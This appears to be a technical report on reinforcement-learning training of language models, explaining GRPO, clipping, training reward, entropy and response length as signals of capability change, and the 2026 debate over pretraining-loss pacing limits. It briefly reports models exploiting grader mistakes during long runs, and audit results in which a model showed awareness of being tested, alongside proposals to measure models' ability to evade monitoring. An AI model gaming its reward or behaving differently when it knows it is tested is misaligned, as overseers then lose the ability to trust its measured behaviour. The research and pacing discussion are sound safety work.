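# Training reward, policy entropy and response length as signals of capability change during reinforcement learning of language models

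## What a reinforcement-learning run records

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the better-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training. By then the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and has usually had some training on example answers. Reinforcement learning can then greatly change what the model can do. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

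Finding out what a model can do during training requires an evaluation, and evaluations take enough resources that developers run them only occasionally. Between evaluations, the training software logs, among other quantities, the reward the model earns on its training problems, the entropy of its token choices, and the length of its responses. These three get most of the attention, and they are a natural first place to look for a change in ability without running a full evaluation. What they measure depends on how the training works, so the training needs to be explained first.

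### The training loop

The reinforcement learning discussed here uses verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with training on human preferences, where the score comes from subjective judgments. Mathematics and programming are the usual subjects, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests.

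One round of training goes like this:

1. The software draws a batch of problems and gives each one to the model as a prompt.
2. The model writes several responses to each prompt. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This continues until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. One complete response is a rollout. The model, seen as a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, is the policy.
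3. A program grades every rollout.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens from the better rollouts become more probable and tokens from the worse ones less so.
5. The software throws the rollouts away, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, which produced about 5.3 million graded responses. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, the grader ran the code against test cases. A second, smaller check rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in the designated tags. DeepSeek-AI did not use a neural network to grade reasoning tasks because it had observed that models tend to exploit such a grader's mistakes during long training runs.

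A rule-based grader can make parsing errors, which then affect the reward. To prevent this, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewrote their 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, they took a problem whose answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, specified the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$, and made the new answer $k + m + n$, which is 19.

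### From rewards to advantages

A success should be reinforced more strongly on a hard problem, where few rollouts score 1, than on an easy one, where nearly all do. The raw score doesn't capture this difference, so algorithms use the advantage, which is how far a rollout scored above or below some baseline.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, trained alongside the policy and often about as large. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and compared each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has become a standard starting point. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

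$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, including tokens in a wrong step that happened to precede a right answer.

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for one problem and two of them are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by eight; some software divides by seven). Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. The update raises the probability of the tokens in each correct rollout with three times the weight it uses to lower the probability of the tokens in each wrong one.

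The same arithmetic for other outcomes:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight rewards are equal, so each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group, whether every rollout solved the problem or every rollout failed.

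Training recipes handle these uniform groups differently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out of the update. *DAPO* uses "dynamic sampling", which keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) states the same condition by requiring every prompt in the batch to have an estimated pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. Either way, the batch that updates the model can differ from the sampled batch, so averages over the two can differ.

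### Off-policy updates and clipping

Generating rollouts is often the main bottleneck in training, according to *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a popular open-source implementation. Developers therefore prefer to make several updates from each round of sampling. Both R1-Zero and *DAPO* generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions, with one update per portion. The first update is on-policy because its rollouts come from the exact policy it modifies. By the sixteenth update, the policy has changed fifteen times since it generated the rollouts. Updates that use rollouts from a different policy, usually an older version of the same one, are off-policy.

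Some systems run generation and training at the same time on separate processors. *Part II* (2025), which introduces one such system, ROLL Flash, caps how many versions a rollout's policy may lag behind the current one. Khatri and colleagues settled on a maximum of eight steps. Even without any delay, the software that generates text and the software that computes updates can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Hugging Face notes that this alone turns an on-policy problem into an off-policy one.

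To account for the change, the algorithm tracks a ratio for each token:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{the token's probability under the current policy}}{\text{its probability under the policy that sampled it}}$$

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move this ratio. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

to the quantity that the update tries to increase, where clip holds $\rho$ within the stated bounds and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. In practice this works as a switch, which Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, write out explicitly. If the advantage is positive and the ratio has passed 1.2, the token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below 0.8, the same happens. (GRPO's original form also subtracts a penalty for drifting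 away from a fixed reference model, though many later recipes leave that out.)

The limit is relative, so it restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping applies. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never restricts its rise. *DAPO* raised the upper bound on the probability ratio to 1.28 and left the lower bound at 0.8, a change called Clip-Higher that many later recipes adopted. DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to the much larger value of 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of the full R1 model, reporting that low values remove the gradient for many tokens and high values risk instability.

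### Training reward

Training reward is the average reward of the responses sampled in each batch, plotted by training step. If the reward is 1 for a response the grader accepts and 0 for one it rejects, with no other terms added, this average is the share of sampled responses that the grader accepted.

Training reward often combines more than one score. Hugging Face's software logs the weighted sum of all the reward functions, averaged over the batch, and a separate average for each function. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. If each is worth 1 point, a model that learns to use the required tags but solves no more problems than before can gain a full point of training reward.

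Length penalties also count toward the total reward. *DAPO* allows responses of up to 20,480 tokens and applies a penalty that grows from 0 to −1 over the last 4,096. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through that range, so its reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whereas the same answer in 16,000 tokens would receive 1.

The reward scale also varies. *DAPO* gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the GRPO reward as 1 or 0. The choice doesn't affect the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or stretch. But it does change the plotted curve, so a batch with half its answers right averages 0 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second.

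Finally, each point on the curve comes from a new sample of problems. At 32 problems per step, one batch can easily be harder than the next, so the curve fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the policy. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter, plots a moving average of its metrics for this reason.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. When the policy is about to produce the token at position $t$ of a response $o$ to a question $q$, the entropy of its choice is

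$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} \pi(v \mid q, o_{<t}) \, \ln \pi(v \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $o_{<t}$ is the response so far, and $\pi(v \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability the policy gives to token $v$. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "so" and "but". If the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats, the maximum for two tokens. The entropy falls to 0.325 nats when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.056 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when one token is certain. Real vocabularies are much larger, and with 100,000 equally likely tokens the entropy would be about 11.5 nats.

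Policy entropy is the average of $H_t$ over all tokens in the sampled rollouts. Each $H_t$ is computed from the probabilities at position $t$, so the token sampled there affects policy entropy only by changing the context for later positions.

Average entropy depends on how tokens are weighted. Hao and colleagues pool all tokens, so longer responses count for more, while the formula in Zhang and colleagues averages within each response and then across responses. For one rollout of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.2 and another of 900 tokens with an average of 0.4, the pooled average is 0.38 and the per-response average is 0.30. From here on, "entropy" means the pooled average unless stated otherwise. Hugging Face's logger also has a setting that excludes truncated responses from the average, so entropy values from runs with different settings may not be directly comparable.

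Policy entropy, like reward, is measured on training problems. Hao and colleagues report that the policy shows similar uncertainty on problems outside the training set.

### Response length

Response length is the average number of tokens in a rollout, including the reasoning before the final answer. When the model calls tools such as a code interpreter, Hugging Face excludes the tool output from the count.

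Every run has a maximum response length, and the software cuts off any rollout that reaches it. A truncated response normally has no final answer, so the grader marks it wrong, and its length is recorded as the limit. If six of eight rollouts finish after 4,000 tokens each and the other two are cut off at a limit of 8,000, the average length is 5,000. If the limit were 16,000 and those two finished at 12,000, the average would be 6,000, even though the policy had not changed. Hugging Face's training library also logs two numbers that help show when the limit is affecting the average. In this example, the average length of responses that ended on their own rises from 4,000 to 6,000, and the share of responses that were truncated falls from 25% to zero.

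Limits on response length vary widely between runs. *DeepSeekMath* used a limit of 1,024 tokens in early 2024. R1-Zero started with 32,768, and DeepSeek-AI raised it to 65,536 at step 8,200. Response length and accuracy both jumped at that point. Someone who saw the length curve without knowing that the limit had changed could mistake the jump for something the policy had learned on its own.

Some recipes end the model's reasoning before the response reaches the hard length limit. Khatri and colleagues allow 12,288 tokens for reasoning. If the model is still reasoning then, the software inserts a sentence to the effect that time is up, and the model has to write its answer. This keeps most responses from ending without an answer, and it caps the recorded length. The update formula also affects length, since dividing each rollout's contribution by its length changes how strongly training discourages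 long wrong answers.

### Why the log is cheap and an evaluation is not

Training already produces the reward, policy entropy and response length, or nearly everything needed to compute them. The algorithm needs the rewards to compute advantages, so averaging them takes one more line of code. Counting tokens is trivial. Entropy takes slightly more work, because it requires the whole probability distribution, while the update requires only the probability of the token that was drawn. The model computes that distribution anyway, so the extra step is to multiply each probability by its negative logarithm and add up the results. Some software still makes this calculation optional. *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a reference page for the settings of the open-source training library verl, lists it as off by default.

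An evaluation requires problems that were not used in training, new responses to all of them, and grading. Khatri and colleagues tested the policy every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems with 16 responses each, or 16,000 responses in total. One training step used 768, so a single evaluation took about as many responses as 21 training steps. Evaluating every 100 steps added a tolerable overhead of roughly a fifth, but evaluating at every step would have multiplied the amount of generation more than twentyfold.

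That was only one test set, in one subject, with answers that a short program can check. Many abilities are harder to test. If the task is to repair a bug in a large piece of software, every attempt needs its own working copy of the software, tools for the model, and time for the tests to run, often over dozens of exchanges. A developer who wants to measure several such abilities has to build and run an environment for each.

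Evaluations are sparse. The run in Manning's chapter logs its metrics at every step but measures accuracy only every 50 steps. In verl, periodic testing and checkpoint saving are both off unless the user sets a frequency. Checkpoints are stored copies of the model that someone could evaluate later.

### Held-out performance

Held-out performance is accuracy on problems the model was not trained on. There are two broad kinds, depending on where the problems come from.

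An in-distribution test set comes from the same source as the training problems, and an out-of-distribution test set comes from a different one. Khatri and colleagues made their in-distribution set by setting aside 1,000 random problems from a collection of about 53,000 and training on the rest. Their out-of-distribution set was the 2024 AIME, which is also mathematics and calls for the same style of reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions related to two English-language collections, GSM8K and MATH, and treated every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including Chinese-language mathematics tests. A programming test is further from mathematics training than another mathematics competition is, and a test of willingness to follow safety rules is further still. "Out-of-distribution" covers all of these, so it helps to say which one is meant.

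The policy samples its answers at random, so it may get the same problem right on only 25% of attempts. Accuracy can therefore be defined as pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, averaged over the problems in the test. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling many answers per problem and taking the share that are correct. *DAPO* samples 32 answers for each AIME problem. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so with a single attempt at each, one lucky answer would raise the score by more than three percentage points.

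pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

for that problem. With $p$ = 0.25, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@8 is about 0.90.

When there is more than one problem, two policies can have the same pass@1 but different pass@K. If one policy solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first policy's pass@8 is above 0.99, while the second's is still 0.5. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, reported a similar difference between metrics. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among K sampled answers on GSM8K and MATH, but did not improve pass@K. Whether a model has improved may therefore depend on which metric a developer has in mind.

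pass@1 looks a lot like a training reward of 1s and 0s, and on the same problems with the same sampling settings the two would estimate the same thing. The settings often differ, however. verl's defaults draw tokens at random from the full distribution during training, but pick the single most probable token at each position during validation. *DAPO* samples its AIME answers only from the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. A gap between the training curve and a test score can therefore come from the way the software draws tokens, before any difference between the problems comes into it.

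## What a signal of capability change has to do

Someone watching a training log between evaluations might want to track how good the model is now, detect whether it has just become much better at something, or forecast whether it soon will. Each task needs its own kind of evidence, and a quantity that tracks capability well can be useless for detecting or forecasting a change.

### Tracking, detecting and forecasting

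A quantity tracks held-out performance if the two rise and fall together. Researchers usually test this by evaluating a series of checkpoints and correlating the scores with the quantity logged at the same steps. High correlations are easy to get this way, because most things in a training run drift in one direction. Suppose ten evenly spaced evaluations give accuracies of 30, 31, 32, 33, 34, 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44%. The number of completed training steps has a correlation of 0.97 with those scores, yet it can't reveal the six-point jump in the middle. A stricter test is to correlate the changes from one evaluation to the next, or to compare several runs at the same step. The step count fails both tests because it rises by the same amount between evaluations and is identical across runs at the same step.

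To detect a jump in performance, a signal has to change visibly when the jump happens and stay fairly steady the rest of the time. Testing this requires a set of runs in which frequent evaluations have already located the jumps. The researcher measures the share of jumps the signal detects and counts its false alarms. Both measures are needed, because a signal that fires at every step detects every jump. If jumps are rare, most alarms can be false even when the signal seldom fires without a jump. Detection also has to be fast enough to be useful during the run. The research organisation Epoch AI built a method for detecting accelerations in AI progress from benchmark scores, and in simulations it reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. That is fast for tracking an industry, but a training run that lasts a few weeks needs much faster detection.

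To forecast a capability change, a signal has to move before performance does, early enough for someone to act. Its predictions also have to be tested on data that weren't used to make them, because a good fit to past data proves little. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took two training runs of 200 steps and fitted two formulas relating test scores to compute. One formula levels off at a ceiling, while the other keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both accounted for more than 99% of the variation on average, and the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. The researchers then extended both runs to step 350. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the rising curve, but the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, so the rising curve increasingly overpredicted its scores. Predictions held up well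 for mathematics tests and were less reliable for coding and planning tests. All of these predictions were of smooth progress, which is easier to forecast than a jump.

A curve could track capability closely but show every change late. If training reward matched held-out accuracy exactly but with a 50-step delay, the correlation between them over a run of several thousand steps could be close to 1. The developer would still see each jump 50 steps after it happened.

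### How much a batch average can hide

Detection also has to contend with noise, and the amount is easy to work out for training reward. Take a batch of 512 prompts with 8 rollouts each, a reward of 1 or 0, and an average accuracy of 30%. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of solving a given prompt, which varies from prompt to prompt. The standard error of the batch average, meaning its typical distance from the policy's true average, is

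$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{512}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{8}\right)}$$

The first term inside the brackets comes from the random choice of prompts for the batch, and the second from randomness in the individual rollouts.

If the policy has the same 30% chance of solving every prompt, the first term is zero and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/4096}$, or about 0.7 percentage points. If instead it always solves 30% of the prompts and never solves the rest, the eight rollouts for each prompt always agree. The batch then contains only 512 independent results, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/512}$, or about 2.0 points. Real training sets lie between these extremes. Extra rollouts per prompt reduce only the error from sampling rollouts. Cheng and colleagues used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, which would lower the 0.7 to 0.5 and leave the 2.0 unchanged.

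Suppose 2% of the prompts, about ten per batch, depend on one skill, and that from one step to the next the policy goes from always failing on them to always succeeding. The batch average rises from 30% to 32%. Both batch averages are noisy, so the standard error of the difference between them is 1.0 to 2.9 points, and a two-point rise is borderline detectable at best.

Averaging over more steps makes a jump easier to detect. With 20 batches before the change and 20 after, the standard error of the difference drops to between 0.2 and 0.6 points, so a two-point jump should stand out. But the developer has to wait 20 steps and rule out ordinary improvement. If accuracy was already climbing by 0.1 points per step, the second window would average two points higher than the first without any jump.

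The log contains, or could contain, the information needed to detect the change. Ten prompts going from 0 correct out of 8 to 8 out of 8 would be unmistakable if someone examined them together. That requires knowing beforehand which prompts depend on the skill, and the same prompts don't recur often. Cheng and colleagues trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, so at 512 per step a full pass takes about 94 steps. Filtering can make the average even less sensitive. If a recipe drops prompts whose rollouts all failed or all succeeded, those ten would be missing from the filtered batch both before and after the change.

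### New ability or more reliable use of an old one

A skill is clearly new if the model always failed at it before training and always succeeds afterwards. Most measured gains are harder to classify. A model that goes from solving a problem on 5% of attempts to solving it on 80% has become far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training.

In April 2025 Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly produces this kind of reliability. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before reinforcement learning. The trained models had higher pass@1. When both got many attempts per problem, the base model caught up or moved ahead. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual reading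 of this result: training makes better use of correct solutions that were already likely and loses some of the unlikely ones. If the base model can solve at least as many problems given enough tries, then the higher pass@1 is no proof that the trained model can do anything new. (The comparison is between averages, so a few newly solved problems could be hiding among a larger number of lost ones.)

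The training algorithm makes such losses plausible. If the policy solves a problem on 1% of attempts, all eight rollouts in a group fail 92% of the time, and a group of failures produces no update. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model with two competing approaches to a problem, in which the policy can settle on the wrong one before it samples the rare right one. The model predicts that losses will concentrate on problems at the edge of the base model's ability, since the base model has little ability to lose on problems it can't solve at all. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning supply no reward to learn from. The DELTA experiments test this directly on programming tasks that the base model never solves.

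One reply is that pass@k at large k gives the base model too much credit. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1024 of 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but with enough attempts bad reasoning will sometimes end in a right answer. According to Cheng and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that the comparison with the base model can change when the grader checks the reasoning as well as the final answer.

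Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer in their ProRL experiments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that they found the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and some tasks unlike the training problems, but levelled off on others.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the distinction itself, arguing that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by improving steps the model can already do. If a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the policy solves the problem about 60% of the time without having learned any new step.

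Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that both camps had observed real effects. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics and measured pass@1 and pass@1024 (the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts) before and after. The most common result, especially on mathematics tests, was that pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 fell on the same task, while its pass@1024 rose. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming test.

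They also used a language model to sort Qwen's responses to 240 questions by strategy. With 16 responses per question, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to that question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time.

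The same caution applies at 1,024 attempts. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the problem's pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. This looks like a new ability, though the base model could already produce the solution. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that reweighting strategies the model already has can raise or lower pass@k at large k. In the strictest sense, the policy never gains a new solution, because even before training it gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. A definition of "new" therefore has to specify the number of attempts, as in "unsolved in 1,024 attempts before training and solved within 1,024 after".

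The relevant number of attempts depends on the use. An AI agent repairing software may get one try, so pass@1 matters. Someone attacking a computer system may be able to fail a thousand times and need only one success. Training reward is close to pass@1 on the training problems, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that pass@1 can't be used to infer how pass@k changes at large k. Training reward can therefore rise whether the model, given many attempts, solves more problems than before or fewer.

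### Pretraining loss and the gains it misses

These questions became part of a policy argument in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

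Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not write. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average. Lower is better. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and 0.761 to about 47%. (Policy entropy also involves logarithms of probabilities, but it describes the model's uncertainty about its own output and has no right answer to compare with.)

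Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and about 0.156 per year after that.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it, partly because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The figures below are from his reply, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores are from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines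 many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses are comparable only within each company, because the two companies used different test text and divided it into tokens differently. From GPT-4o to o3 the score rose 22 points while loss barely changed, and the three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss to three decimal places. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a separate news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the same scores for the four OpenAI models. Epoch AI's own public index has o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06,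 so Anthropic's in-house scores are close to the public ones.

This is strong evidence that a lot of capability came after pretraining, but reinforcement learning may not account for all of it. o1 and o3 also write long reasoning before they answer, so they use more computation on each question than GPT-4o does.

Pachocki's own post lists progress outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. 机器之心 summarises other arguments for using loss. Loss condenses a broad range of abilities into one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. It might give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and it is available before a possibly risky stage of reinforcement learning begins. Loss also moved with capability in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and a score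 of 179.4, against 0.279 and 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Loss therefore tracks capability only loosely, and how loosely varies by period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. In 2026 loss fell about seven times faster than before, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. Kaplan agrees that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

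Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss would change what developers do. They could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by adjusting the end of pretraining. They could also start from a smaller pretrained model and apply much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because heavy optimisation magnifies any flaw in the reward. To support this, Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that had entered the later stages of training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

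Larsen and colleagues accept that developers could game a loss limit, and think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour the limit as one measure among several. Kaplan's counterproposal is similar, keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

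A developer can measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts and overall capability after training ends. The run in between can take thousands of steps, and for most of them the only measurements available are those in the training log.

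## How closely training reward follows held-out performance

Training reward is the obvious stand-in for an evaluation because it is already close to an accuracy score. It is most likely to work when the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, the same program grades both, and the run stays stable. Under those conditions, held-out accuracy rises along a smooth curve, which researchers have extrapolated well past the data they fitted. Under other conditions, either reward or test accuracy can rise while the other stays flat.

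### Held-out problems from the same collection

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) measuring how accuracy grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They tested it on the 1,000 problems they had set aside, and its accuracy followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, in the compute $C$:

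$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the average pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later scores were close to the prediction. They did the same with a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, fitting up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checking up to 45,000. The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the formula. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards and 74% when fitted from 5,000. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings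 within about 1.5 points of one another, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

The forecasts leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, when reward climbs quickly and almost linearly. They also work only for recipes that stay stable. The study's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the length limit was cutting off more than 10% of responses, and a curve fitted before that point would not have predicted the instability.

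Early scores are also a poor way to choose between training recipes. Raising the response limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the level at which performance eventually plateaued, and larger batches had a similar effect. Someone comparing reward curves after a day of training might well have picked the recipe with the lower plateau.

Khatri and colleagues fitted accuracy on held-out problems, not training reward. They held problems out because their runs go through the training set several times. Their result shows that accuracy on fresh problems from the same collection is predictable in a stable run, but not that the logged reward would have served as well.

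Even accuracy on held-out problems from the training collection can be a poor guide to performance on other tests. In the largest runs, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose along with accuracy on the held-out problems, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stalled early while held-out accuracy kept improving.

### Log-linear fits and forecasts from pretraining loss

Most runs end long before they level off, which leaves too little information to estimate a ceiling. Several research groups in 2026 therefore used a simpler formula that has no ceiling:

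$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b \, \log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy at a reference amount of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ to the accuracy. The formula approximates a short stretch of the sigmoid.

Some invented numbers show how long the two formulas stay together. Take a sigmoid with a starting accuracy of 35%, a ceiling of 65%, $B$ = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 5,000 GPU-hours, and draw a log-linear curve through its values at 5,000 and 10,000:

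| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| 40,000 | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| 80,000 | 63.2% | 70.0% |

The predictions differ by one point at twice the fitted compute, a difference that would be hard to see on most tests, and by almost seven points at eight times the fitted compute.

This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues could often barely tell the two formulas apart until they extended their runs to nearly twice the compute covered by the fit. For a simplified model of training, they also proved that both formulas stay close to the true curve over a limited range. The computed error was below 1% when the probability of choosing a valid strategy changed by up to 30 percentage points. A good fit to part of a run is therefore weak evidence about where the run will end.

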